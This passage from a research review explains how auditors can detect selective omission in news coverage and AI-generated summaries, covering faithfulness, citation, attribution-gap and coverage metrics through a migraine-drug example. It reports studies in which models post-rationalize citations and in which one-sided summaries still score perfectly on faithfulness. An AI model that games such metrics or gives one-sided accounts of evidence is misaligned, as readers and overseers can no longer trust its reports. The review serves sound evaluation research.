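The 0.887 is a score for recognising important sentences. To test whether the whole system could find omissions, the researchers ran it on 2,453 other events and counted the important statements missing from each outlet's articles. They then compared each outlet's average with published ratings of its bias. The correlation was 0.28 with the ratings from Media Bias Fact Check and 0.32 with those from AllSides, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

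| Type of outlet | Number of outlets | Average important statements missing |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 15.1 |
| Left-centre | 15 | 10.3 |
| Centre | 2 | 8.4 |
| Right-centre | 5 | 8.3 |
| Right | 7 | 8.9 |

Even the centrist outlets missed about eight important statements, almost as many as the right-wing ones. But this count doesn't separate selective omissions from others. Some statements were probably left out only because the articles were short, and a left-wing outlet gets the same score for omitting a fact that hurts the right as for omitting one that hurts the left.

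The test also uses ratings of outlet bias twice. Jaradat and colleagues used them to choose articles as context for judging importance, then checked the results against ratings from two of the same organisations. If a model learns what is important from Reuters articles, outlets that resemble Reuters will seem to omit less. This could have produced some correlation between the results and the ratings even if the system were poor at finding cherry-picking.

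Technical errors can also make an outlet seem to omit facts it reported. If an outlet covers an event in two articles and the system groups only one of them with other coverage of the event, facts in the other article will look missing. The same happens when the system fails to recognise a paraphrase.

### Omission as a clue to fake news

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang et al., December 2025) introduces OmiGraph, a system that uses possible omissions to help decide whether a news item is real or fake. For each item, OmiGraph selects the most similar articles from the preceding few days. A language model then compares sentences from the item with sentences from those articles. For each pair, the model judges whether the item left something out and suggests a reason, such as playing down a political motive.

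OmiGraph then links the sentences in a network and attaches the suggested reasons to the links. A second model learns which patterns in the network tend to accompany fake news, and an existing fake-news detector uses this as extra evidence. Adding OmiGraph raised the F1 scores of the nine detectors tested by about 3 to 17 points on English posts and 3 to 13 points on Chinese ones.

These gains show that the comparison helps to identify fake news, but not that the system identifies omissions correctly, because the data only labels each item as real or fake. In another test, Wang and colleagues had a language model generate the missing context instead of retrieving real articles. BERT's F1 score on English posts was 0.71 alone, 0.75 with the full system, and 0.73 or 0.74 with the generated context. More than half of the gain remained without any comparison with other outlets, so much of it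 may depend little on what those outlets reported.

Wang and colleagues also used a language model to sort the apparent omissions into eight types. Fake news items more often left out comparative data and other people's viewpoints, while real news more often simplified complex issues. An auditor might use these types as a checklist, but they describe the system's own output, which may contain errors.

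### The effect of definitions

All of these systems depend on how someone defines bias. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, tested how much the definition affects the results. They had 354 people in the United States each rate six news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. For each kind, participants received one of three definitions, in a short or a long version. Four language models rated the same articles.

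One of the four kinds was context bias. Some participants were told this meant omitting relevant facts, others treating opposing sources unequally, and others adding needless emotional detail. People's average ratings differed by at most 0.21 points between these definitions, while each model's largest difference was between 0.71 and 0.78 points. The length of the definition did not significantly affect people's ratings.

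People who received the same definition still disagreed a lot. Their agreement was 0.18 for context bias and 0.56 for political bias, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They rated each article without seeing other coverage of the event, so those looking for omitted facts had to rely on their own knowledge to guess what was missing.

*NewsLens* (Bose, 2026) gives a language model a similar task. Separate prompts assign the same model different roles to read an article and list what it leaves out from a progressive, a conservative and a neutral point of view. The system receives only the first 1,500 characters of the article, so it could list a fact as missing when it appears later in the text. Bose tested the system on 15 articles and found no significant differences between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets on its two scores. Neither score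 measures whether the listed omissions are real.

### From news articles to AI summaries

An auditor of AI summaries usually has an advantage over a news researcher, because the summary cites its sources. The auditor can open them, list the facts the summary could have reported, and compare how often favourable and inconvenient ones appear. Groeling similarly listed the available polls and compared how often a network reported rises and falls in them. The auditor also doesn't need to rate the system's politics, because the summary's main claim determines which facts are inconvenient.

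Comparing the answers of several AI systems, as news researchers compare outlets, would be a poor substitute for that list. Summaries A and B have only four facts in common (F1, F4, F5 and F9), and all four are favourable. An auditor who treated only shared facts as important would therefore count only good news and find nothing missing from summary A.

Counting every fact that appears in either summary works better. Each summary then lacks five facts; four of those missing from A are inconvenient, compared with one of those missing from B. But this rule still misses the fact that the first trial excluded people with heart disease (I1), because both summaries leave it out. That exclusion matters a good deal given the heart attacks in the largest trial.

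Working from the sources solves this problem only if they cover the important evidence. If both systems had failed to find study 4, a list based on their citations would not include heart attacks, and neither summary would lose marks for leaving them out. The same can happen in audits of AI answers about the news, where every article the system cites may leave out the same fact. To find such an omission, the auditor has to search for sources that the system didn't cite.

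## Why can a one-sided summary pass a faithfulness test?

Developers of RAG systems usually test the claims in an answer but not the facts it leaves out. The details of these tests determine which omissions they can catch.

### How the metrics work

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a widely used version of faithfulness, for developers who have no reference answers to compare with. It has three steps:

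1. A language model splits the answer into short statements.
2. The model decides whether the retrieved text supports each statement, and explains its reasoning before answering yes or no.
3. The score is F = |V| / |S|, where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the model judged to be supported.

A language model that evaluates another model's output in this way is called an LLM judge.

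Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) use the same ratio in *FActScore*. They had language models write short biographies, then split each one into atomic facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. A model's overall score is its average over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. Users can replace Wikipedia with any other source they trust, such as a collection of papers.

Citation metrics also check whether the answer points to the right passage. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE that does this with an entailment model. It has two scores:

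- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence passes if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation fails if its sentence failed the recall test. It also fails if its passage doesn't entail the sentence alone and the other cited passages entail it without help.

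Newer versions of these tests mostly change the models or the material being checked. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore with the same formula. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends claim-by-claim checks to images, audio and video. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used a recent release of RAGAS with GPT-5.1 as the judge, where the original used GPT-3.5. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) usefully describes faithfulness as a form of precision. Precision is the share of a system's statements that are correct, so it doesn't depend on what the system left out.

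### What they catch

The metrics are fairly good at measuring how many of a text's claims a source supports. When Min and colleagues tested Perplexity in 2023, Wikipedia supported only 71.5% of the facts in its biographies, even though it had a search engine. One biography said a baseball player had been the league's Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, but the best automated checker for each system gave an estimated score within two percentage points of the human one.

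Es and colleagues tested their faithfulness metric on 50 questions about recent events. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with a Wikipedia passage and once without it, and human annotators chose the more faithful answer. The metric agreed with the annotators 95% of the time, while ChatGPT's own faithfulness ratings from 0 to 10 agreed with them 72% of the time. But the test only compared answers written with and without the passage, not balanced answers with one-sided ones.

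An audit of omission still needs these checks. If a summary gets the heart attacks wrong, it hasn't properly informed readers about them, but a simple search for missing topics might still count them as covered.

### Scoring the migraine summaries

All nine supporting claims in each migraine summary are accurate, so both summaries score 9/9 for faithfulness. If we treat each claim as a separate sentence with its own citation, both also score 9/9 for citation recall and citation precision.

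The opening sentence, which calls the drug effective and safe, doesn't distinguish the two summaries either. It has no citation, so including it lowers citation recall to 9/10 for both. A strict judge that read all four studies together should also reject it as unfaithful because of study 4's results, so both summaries would score 9/10 on faithfulness too. A judge that read one study at a time might accept it because of study 1. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* checked RAGAS statements against documents one at a time because the documents would not all fit in the model's context.

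A related weakness of FActScore is that it assumes pieces of information in the knowledge source do not conflict. Min and colleagues warn against using it where conflicts are common. Studies 1 and 4 disagree about whether the drug reduces migraine days.

Deleting inconvenient claims from summary B usually does its score no harm:

| Version of summary B | Supported claims | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
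| As written | 9 of 9 | 1.000 |
| Without the heart attacks (I7) | 8 of 8 | 1.000 |
| Without any inconvenient claims | 5 of 5 | 1.000 |
| As written, but the judge wrongly rejects the week-24 result (I2) | 8 of 9 | 0.889 |
| The same, after deleting I2 | 8 of 8 | 1.000 |
| As written, but the judge rejects a favourable claim | 8 of 9 | 0.889 |
| The same, after deleting I7 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |

Deleting an inconvenient claim doesn't change the faithfulness score if every claim is supported, and it raises the score if the judge has rejected that claim. The judge could easily reject I2, since comparing results at two time points is harder than confirming that nobody died.

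Deleting an inconvenient claim lowers the score only when the judge has accepted that claim and rejected another. Even then the drop is small, and deleting a favourable claim would lower the score just as much. Replacing the claim about heart attacks with one about the drug's effect on nausea (F12) would bring the score back to 0.889. A developer who tuned a system to maximise faithfulness would therefore have no particular reason to keep bad news in its summaries.

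Gao and colleagues showed that a system can get a nearly perfect citation score while omitting most of the expected short answers. They used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. This scored 98.7% for both citation recall and citation precision, but a separate comparison with reference answers showed that the copied sentences contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's own answers. In another experiment, they generated four ChatGPT answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised citation recall from 73.6% to 84.8%, while the share of expected answers stayed almost the same, going from 40.4% to 40.2%.

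Min and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They wrote that a model could raise its FActScore by stating fewer facts, and they recommended reporting the number of facts alongside the score. That would help with very short answers but not with the migraine summaries, which are equally long. They also gave an example of an accurate but incomplete biography of Mary I of England, which described how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen.

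### Missing findings and missing qualifiers

Whether a support check can detect an omission depends on what is missing. If summary A leaves out a separate finding, such as that the largest trial showed no reduction in migraine days (I6), its other claims remain true, including the claim that attacks were shorter on the drug. Improving the judge would not help, because the omission leaves no faulty claim to find.

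Dropping a qualifier is different because it changes a claim the summary makes. Both summaries say that patients with chronic migraine had fewer headache days than the placebo group at week 12 (F5). If summary A dropped "at week 12", Study 2 would no longer entail the claim, because it found no difference at week 24. A strict judge should then reject the claim, and summary A would score 8/9.

A lenient judge might accept the claim, since nearly all its words appear in the study. The wording can also be ambiguous, since "The drug works" might mean that it works for people in general or only for some people. "The drug works in adults" entails the second meaning but not the first. Most readers will probably take the first meaning. Peters and Chin-Yee counted this kind of broadening in AI summaries of research.

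There is some evidence on how strict current checkers are, but it doesn't establish how they treat qualifiers. In *LatentAudit*, Yu, Xing and Han (2026) built a checker that compares a model's internal activations with a representation of the evidence. They tested it on supported answers and on unsupported ones, where the evidence contradicted the answer, came from the wrong source, or was about the right topic but incomplete.

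The incomplete cases were the hardest. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the checker scored about 0.99 at separating supported answers from contradicted ones with both Llama-2 and Llama-3, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With incomplete evidence, it scored 0.82 with Llama-2 and 0.855 with Llama-3. On biomedical questions, many of its errors came from incomplete evidence that shared a lot of wording with the answer. A claim that has lost its qualifier also shares most of its wording with the source, so it may be similarly hard to catch. But this experiment isn't a direct test of that, because it removed evidence from the source and left the answer unchanged.

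Older checkers had related problems. When ChatGPT judged facts for FActScore, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones. ALCE's entailment model could only output yes or no, and ChatGPT did poorly when Gao and colleagues asked it to identify partial support. Both findings are from 2023, and newer models may well be stricter.

But even recent judges don't apply the same standard. Levy and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 score 220 examples that GPT-5.1 had already scored, using the same instructions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.44. In a second comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the absolute scores differed but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. A faithfulness score of 0.9 therefore means little unless the auditor knows which judge produced it.

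An auditor who cares about qualifiers should test the judge first. One way is to take accurate claims from real summaries, delete a qualifier from each, and count how many of the altered claims the judge rejects. The auditor should also run the judge on the original claims, because a judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the altered ones.

### Metrics with misleading names

Several metrics have names that suggest they measure completeness. In ALCE, for example, "citation recall" is the share of an answer's sentences that have adequate citations. It is not the share of relevant sources that the answer cited, although "recall" usually means the share of relevant items that a system found.

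"Contextual recall", also called context recall, measures whether evidence is missing from the retrieved text, not from the answer. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define it as whether the retrieved text contains everything needed to answer the question. If answering the migraine question requires the evidence about heart attacks, both systems get full marks for retrieving study 4, although only summary B mentions the heart attacks.

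The quickest way to see what a metric measures is to look at its denominator:

| Metric | Counted out of | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | Statements in the answer | Retrieved text supports the statement |
| FActScore | Atomic facts in the answer | Chosen knowledge source supports the fact |
| Citation recall | Sentences in the answer | Cited passages together support the sentence |
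| Citation precision | Citations in the answer | Citation is relevant to a supported sentence |
| Contextual recall | Information needed for a good answer | Retrieved text contains the information |

Only contextual recall starts from something outside the answer, but it doesn't check the answer itself. Coverage metrics do both by checking a summary against a reference list of facts.

Other metric names can also mislead. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use "comprehensiveness" to mean whether citations cover the key points in an answer. Summary A would do well on that too. RAGAS has an answer relevance score, which Es and colleagues say penalises incomplete answers. A language model reads the answer and makes several guesses at the question, and the score is the similarity between those guesses and the real question. Anyone reading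 summary A would guess that the question was whether the migraine drug was safe and effective, so the score should be high.

### High faithfulness with poor evidence

Faithfulness scores can stay high when a system has poor evidence or none. Bal and Puhan had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions with five methods of retrieving passages, and then with no passages. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages and 0.978 without them. The answers written without passages were much less relevant to the questions, scoring 0.287 compared with at least 0.658 for the others.

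This happens because DeepEval, the software that calculated the scores, measures faithfulness by looking for claims that contradict the retrieved text, as Bal and Puhan explain. If there is no retrieved text, no claim can contradict it. Under the original RAGAS formula, the same answers should score zero because nothing supports them. An auditor therefore needs to check which definition a tool uses. Looking for contradictions is also a weaker test for missing qualifiers, since "the drug works" doesn't contradict "the drug works in adults".

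The differences between the five retrieval methods are more informative than the 0.978. One method tries to avoid retrieving similar passages, which caused it to miss more of the evidence that the questions needed. Its contextual recall was 0.775, compared with 0.887 for a plain similarity search. Losing that evidence barely changed faithfulness, which was 0.893 compared with 0.897, although the scores may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers.

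Levy and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They built many RAG systems from different components and measured how well each one retrieved relevant documents and how faithful its answers were. The correlation between the two was -0.01. About 5% of the systems had high faithfulness but poor retrieval. When they enlarged the document collection from about 5,000 to 200,000, relevant documents became harder to find, but faithfulness showed no lasting decline. They suspect that other documents contained enough overlapping material to support the answers.

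These are averages for whole systems, so they don't show that retrieval is irrelevant to any particular answer. The benchmarks also consist mainly of questions with a definite answer, not disputes with evidence on both sides. But if faithfulness doesn't reveal that a system missed the document containing a simple answer, it probably won't reveal that a system missed a contrary trial.

In *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 200 questions about Cambodian telecom documents. The search put the correct passage among its top three results for only 28.5% of the questions. The most faithful model, Qwen3.5-9B, still scored 0.859 for faithfulness, but only 0.303 for factual correctness, which compares the answer with one written by experts. A model can evidently stick closely to the passages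 it receives even when they are the wrong ones.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A cited passage can support a claim without being the reason the model made it. A model may take an answer from its training, or reach one early, and then cite a passage that fits, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They distinguish citation correctness, which requires the passage to support the claim, from citation faithfulness, which also requires the passage to have influenced what the model wrote. The metrics above test only for support.

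Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by having Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, answer questions with citations. They then added a few words from an answer to a passage that did not really support it, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it was a random passage and 57% of the time if it was a relevant passage that the model had not cited before.

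Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

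When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in relevant passages that the model had not previously cited, 9% to 15% of citations moved on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% moved on a set based on other web pages. They also tested passages that the model had already cited for another claim. The model had cited all of these before the planting, because that was how they were selected. It cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its answer afterwards, so the high rate is not evidence that planting attracted citations.

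The experiment also included three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers. None chose citations more faithfully than the original model, and one was about three percentage points worse on the web-based questions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. The agents also had to use five fixed passages instead of searching for themselves, as they had learned to do.

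Some moved citations may not be post-rationalization. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it is arguably following its instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves but did not check by hand how often it applies.

Neither experiment involved conflicting evidence, so neither shows that post-rationalization causes selective omission, but the connection is plausible. If a model concluded that the migraine drug was safe before it looked for citations, it could find a supporting passage for every reassuring claim without citing the evidence about heart attacks. Its citations would pass ALCE's tests but would not show what evidence it had taken into account.

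## How can an auditor tell that a whole source is missing?

A summary's reference list contains only the sources the system cited, so an auditor who works from that list can't discover a source the system missed. Suppose the system behind summary B in the migraine example had never found study 4 and had written only its seven claims about the other three studies. Checked against those three, the summary includes 5 of 10 favourable facts and 2 of 5 inconvenient ones, which looks fairly balanced. Checked against all four, it includes 5 of 12 and 2 of 8, and the omitted facts include the heart attacks.

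The auditor therefore has to build the source pool from something other than the references. There are four main options:

| Starting point | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The system's search logs | Show what the system found and didn't cite | Leave out anything it never found, and may leave out pages it read |
| An independent search | Can find sources that the system missed | Has gaps of its own |
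| Pooled results from several systems | Each system finds sources that others miss | All of them may miss the same source |
| An existing systematic review | Experts have already found and assessed the studies | Goes out of date and covers only its own question |

### Search logs and the attribution gap

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) used search logs to measure the "attribution gap", which is the number of relevant web pages a system visits minus the number it cites. Their data came from LMArena, a site where users put a question to two AI systems and compare the answers. The researchers analysed about 14,000 conversations from March and April 2025 with 11 search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

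They counted every page in a log as relevant, on the assumption that the company had already filtered out the rest, and ignored citations that didn't match the log. They then fitted a hurdle model, which has two parts. One part estimates the chance that an answer has any gap at all, and the other estimates the size of the gap when there is one. Multiplying the two gives the expected gap:

Expected gap = P(gap > 0) × average gap when there is one

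The last two rows of this table give the model's predictions for a standard current-affairs question with five search results:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no logged visits | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Predicted chance of a gap | 10.5% | 70.3% | 99.3% |
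| Predicted gap in pages (95% interval) | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) | 3.04 (2.80–3.28) | 3.12 (2.99–3.25) |

Sonar's median gap in the raw data was 5 pages. This was larger than predicted, probably because Sonar usually visited 10 pages and the standard question allows for only 5.

Strauss and colleagues think GPT-4o appears to do best because OpenAI trims its logs. The logs list almost exactly the pages GPT-4o cites, but 7% of its citations lead to pages that aren't in the log, and a few trials of OpenAI's own search interface showed far more visits. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have produced some of the unlogged citations from memory. But if a log lists only cited pages, the gap between logged and cited pages will be zero however many contrary studies the system read and dropped.

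These systems are now old, but the newer ChatGPT models that Jiang and colleagues measured also cited only a minority of their candidate pages. A candidate is a page that the search returned, which the model did not necessarily read. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examines a tool that writes reports from scientific papers, and finds no relationship between the number of relevant publications that Asta's deep search retrieved and the number of references in the report. For half of the queries, the report had more references than the search had relevant publications, so subtracting the references from the publications would give a negative gap.

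The attribution gap also counts all uncited pages equally. This suits Strauss and colleagues, who are mainly concerned that publishers lose credit and income. But an uncited page may merely repeat a cited one, or it may have shaped the answer. To find selective omission, an auditor has to open the uncited pages and check whether they count for or against the main claim.

### Sources that the logs don't contain

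Even a complete log can't list a source that the system never found, so the auditor also needs to search independently. This search will have gaps too. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which assembled a large collection of research papers, found that every index it tried was slow to add recent preprints, and that some older paywalled papers had no abstract in any of them. A new trial with bad results could easily be missing from both the summary and the auditor's pool. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a review of research on academic ebook collections, tells readers to treat its negative statements as "not located" under its search method, not as proof that no such work exists. Auditors should be equally careful about calling a source pool complete.

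The system may also have access to pages that the auditor's search doesn't return. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews cited pages that were not in the search results retrieved for the same queries.

Pooling the sources that several systems find can fill some of these gaps, because different systems tend to find different sources, but the combined results can still be far from complete. *MUSES* (2026) tested many ways of ranking papers to predict which unfamiliar ones a researcher would cite next. In more than a third of cases, no ranking had a correct paper in its top 100. A migraine audit should do better, because searching for trials of a named drug is easier than predicting someone's reading. Still, agreement among several search tools doesn't show that they have found everything.

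A systematic review is often the best place to start, and Gumus used Cochrane reviews this way to test medical agents. But many questions have no recent review, and a review can't include trials that appeared after its search. Reviewers also miss relevant papers, as Greenberg and Gøtzsche both found. An auditor should search for studies published since the review and check whether critics have identified earlier studies that it missed.

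An auditor can sometimes name a required source in advance. States United's *AI and Elections* tested whether AI platforms directed American voters to their state's official election website and found in late 2025 and early 2026 that they did so inconsistently. This test doesn't need a full source pool, but it works only when everyone agrees which source belongs in the answer.

### Which news sources AI systems cite

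Several studies have counted the sources that AI search cites without trying to find what it left out. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations by 12 models from the same platform that Strauss and colleagues used. About 9% of the citations led to news outlets. Yang classed each outlet as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning according to whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its stories on Twitter.

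Left-leaning outlets received 26.3% of Google's news citations, 23.6% of Perplexity's and 14.5% of OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% and 1.2%, and centrist outlets received most of the rest. OpenAI's models also relied heavily on a few outlets, and Reuters alone received 22.8% of the models' news citations.

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, recorded what five models searched for and read, as well as what they cited. Every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 US midterms, they asked the models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races, collecting more than 15,750 answers.

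When asked the same question on the same day, most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to candidates' own sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. The outlet cited most often was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok.

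Some of these differences began with the search queries. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers but for candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini searched mostly for positions and rarely for polls. An auditor who built a source pool from Claude's logs alone would probably have little material on the candidates' positions, and wouldn't notice if Claude's answers left them out.

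### A lean in the sources or a lean in the omissions

None of these figures shows selective omission, because they cover only what the systems cited, not what was available. Suppose there are 40 relevant articles on a topic, 30 from left-leaning outlets and 10 from right-leaning ones. If a summary cites six left-leaning articles and two right-leaning ones, its source list leans left, but it has omitted 80% of each group. Citing four of each would balance the list but omit 87% of the left-leaning articles and 60% of the right-leaning ones.

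The imbalance Yang found remained after he adjusted for the topic of the question, the user's country and other factors. He takes this as evidence that it comes mainly from the systems and not from what users ask. But he says his data don't include the articles each system passed over and can't separate the effects of retrieval from those of choosing citations.

An outlet's politics is also a poor guide to what a particular article says. A left-leaning newspaper may well publish the story that most damages a Democratic candidate. To measure selective omission, an auditor has to sort sources by whether their content supports the summary's main claim, as Leng did with the four diet trials.

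### Asking systems for contradicting evidence

Most citation tests reward systems only for finding support. In the biomedical track at TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems, they must also look for contradictions. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which each system received 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions, with "slightly outdated" lists of supporting papers. For each sentence, the system had to search 26.8 million PubMed records for up to three new supporting papers and up to three contradicting ones. If it found both, it had to list the contradicting papers first.

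The systems were much worse at finding contradicting papers than supporting ones. With a language model as the judge, the best F1 score was 67.7 out of 100 for supporting papers and 15.7 for contradicting ones. Experts also judged 244 abstracts for 10 of the questions. By their judgments, the organisers' baseline was the best system at finding contradictions, with 8.3% precision and 10% recall. Even 10% overstates the recall, because a system got full marks for a sentence if it found one contradicting paper. The organisers scored recall this way because the experts had not judged every paper that the systems returned.

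Some of the scores may be low because there are few contradictions. For example, one sentence describes cannabidiol as a non-psychoactive chemical found in cannabis, which few papers are likely to dispute.

Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), who entered a system in the track, offer another explanation in *Negation is Not Semantic*. Search tools rank papers mainly by topic, and a paper reporting that a drug failed has the same topic as one reporting that it worked. Supporting papers are also more common, so they tend to fill the top results.

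The team tested five designs on SciFact, a set of 5,183 abstracts labelled with the claims they support or contradict. They scored each design by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the first result is correct, half a point if the first correct result comes second, and so on. A plain keyword search scored 0.93 for supporting evidence and 0.11 for contradicting evidence. The final design searched more deeply for contradictions and kept only sentences with negative phrases such as "no evidence of". It scored 0.81 for support and 0.75 for contradiction.

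Sahoo and colleagues recommend keyword search over meaning-based search, but a meaning-based search with the same filter scored 0.77 for contradictions, so the filter seems to matter more than the type of search. The filter also misses contradictions that contain no negative phrase. It could catch the finding that patients in study 4 had "no fewer migraine days than on placebo" (I6), but not that they had "more heart attacks than on placebo" (I7). On the TREC task, with a far larger collection, the design's F1 score for contradictions was only 8.6.

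In another TREC task, systems wrote cited answers and lost marks for citing papers that contradicted their sentences. Sahoo and colleagues' system had no such citations, and 98.8% of its sentences had a supporting citation. But the team ran out of time to include the contradiction search in this task, so the language model received only papers the system had selected as support. A contradiction rate of zero may therefore mean only that a system never searched for contrary evidence.

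### Loaded questions

The wording of a question could make retrieval even more one-sided. One TREC question was "Why are genetically modified foods bad?" An early version of Sahoo and colleagues' system began its answer by saying there were several reasons, while the final version began with a neutral description of the foods. The question stayed the same while the model, the search method and the instructions changed, so this isn't a controlled test of wording. Yang cites earlier audits of ordinary search engines in which the political leaning of the results varied with that of the query, so a similar effect in AI search is plausible.

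An auditor can test for this by asking a system separately whether the migraine drug is safe and effective, why it works so well, and why it is dangerous, then comparing the sources it retrieves for each question. The auditor should run each version several times, since retrieval depends partly on chance. The auditor's own search should also include unfavourable wording, such as the drug's name with "heart attack" or "no benefit".

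### Not found or not used

Once an auditor has identified a missing source, a reliable log can show where the system lost it:

- If the source isn't in the search results, the system failed to find it.
- If the source is in the results but the system never opened it, the system passed it over.
- If the system opened the source but its findings aren't in the answer, the loss happened at the writing stage.

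Without such a log, an outsider usually can't tell these cases apart. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), whose author runs a company that helps brands appear in AI search, reports that its audit couldn't observe the hidden search queries, the candidate pages or which sources the system read.

Alternatively, the auditor can give the system the missing source and ask again. If the new answer reports the heart attacks, the original problem was probably retrieval. If it still leaves them out, better retrieval wouldn't have been enough.

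This test needs a control, because giving a system its sources can change its answer even when they are the same ones it found itself. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether AI systems recognise that a research question is still open. One system, Astra, said the question was open in 8% of cases when it did its own search, and in 30% when the researchers supplied the papers it had found. The auditor should therefore run the system several times with its original sources supplied and several times with the missing source added to them, then compare the two sets of answers.

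### Sources that should not count as omissions

A summary can't cite every relevant source. In the TREC task with written answers, the best system cited only 13.6% of the relevant papers in the pool for each topic, although 95% of the papers it cited were relevant. Answers were limited to 250 words, so they inevitably left out most of the relevant papers. Before counting an uncited source as an omission, the auditor should check whether it would have added anything to the summary.

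The auditor should group sources by the trial or event they report, then check whether the summary covers each group. If study 4 appeared as a preprint, a journal article and a dozen news stories, a summary that reported its findings from any one of these would have omitted nothing, and one that used none of them would have missed one source, not fourteen. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, found that duplicates are common in Canadian news. AI models covered the content of paywalled articles almost as often as that of free ones (64% and 70%), usually because another outlet had published the same story for free.

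Automated checks need to look for links as well as names. In the same audit, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. A program that searched only for outlets' names would report many omissions that hadn't happened.

An independent web search will turn up many weak sources, and leaving one out may be good judgement. AI systems sometimes cite weak sources too. Kakimov and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. In a study reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers about foreign policy.

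The auditor should decide what counts as an adequate source before reading what the sources conclude. For the migraine drug, the rule might be to accept any placebo trial with at least 100 patients and any safety study lasting at least a year. An auditor who set the standard afterwards could easily find a reason to exclude study 4 while keeping a favourable trial with the same flaws.

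## How well do coverage metrics find missing facts?

Once an auditor has a source pool, the next step is to list its relevant atomic facts and check which of them the summary reports. Coverage is the share that it reports:

Coverage = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

Deleting the heart attacks from summary B doesn't change its faithfulness score, but it does lower its coverage, because study 4 still reports them.

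### Coverage of the migraine summaries

Summaries A and B each cover 9 of the 20 facts, so both score 0.45. Overall coverage therefore can't tell the one-sided summary from the balanced one. For that, the auditor has to calculate coverage separately for favourable and inconvenient facts:

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| All facts | 9 of 20 (0.45) | 9 of 20 (0.45) |
| Favourable facts | 8 of 12 (0.67) | 5 of 12 (0.42) |
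| Inconvenient facts | 1 of 8 (0.13) | 4 of 8 (0.50) |
| Coverage gap | 0.54 | −0.08 |

The coverage gap is coverage of favourable facts minus coverage of inconvenient ones. It is large for summary A and close to zero for summary B, but a gap in a single summary could be due to chance.

Sorting 20 facts by hand is easy, but a real source pool may contain hundreds. Researchers have automated listing and checking facts. The metrics described below don't report coverage separately by direction, so the auditor has to add that step.

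### Three ways to find missing facts

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) introduced three automated coverage metrics in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*. Each takes a question, an answer and a set of source texts, and lists which facts the answer covers and which it misses.

The first method tests for entailment between atomic facts:

1. A language model splits the answer and each source into atomic facts.
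2. The model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, and splits any that still make two points.
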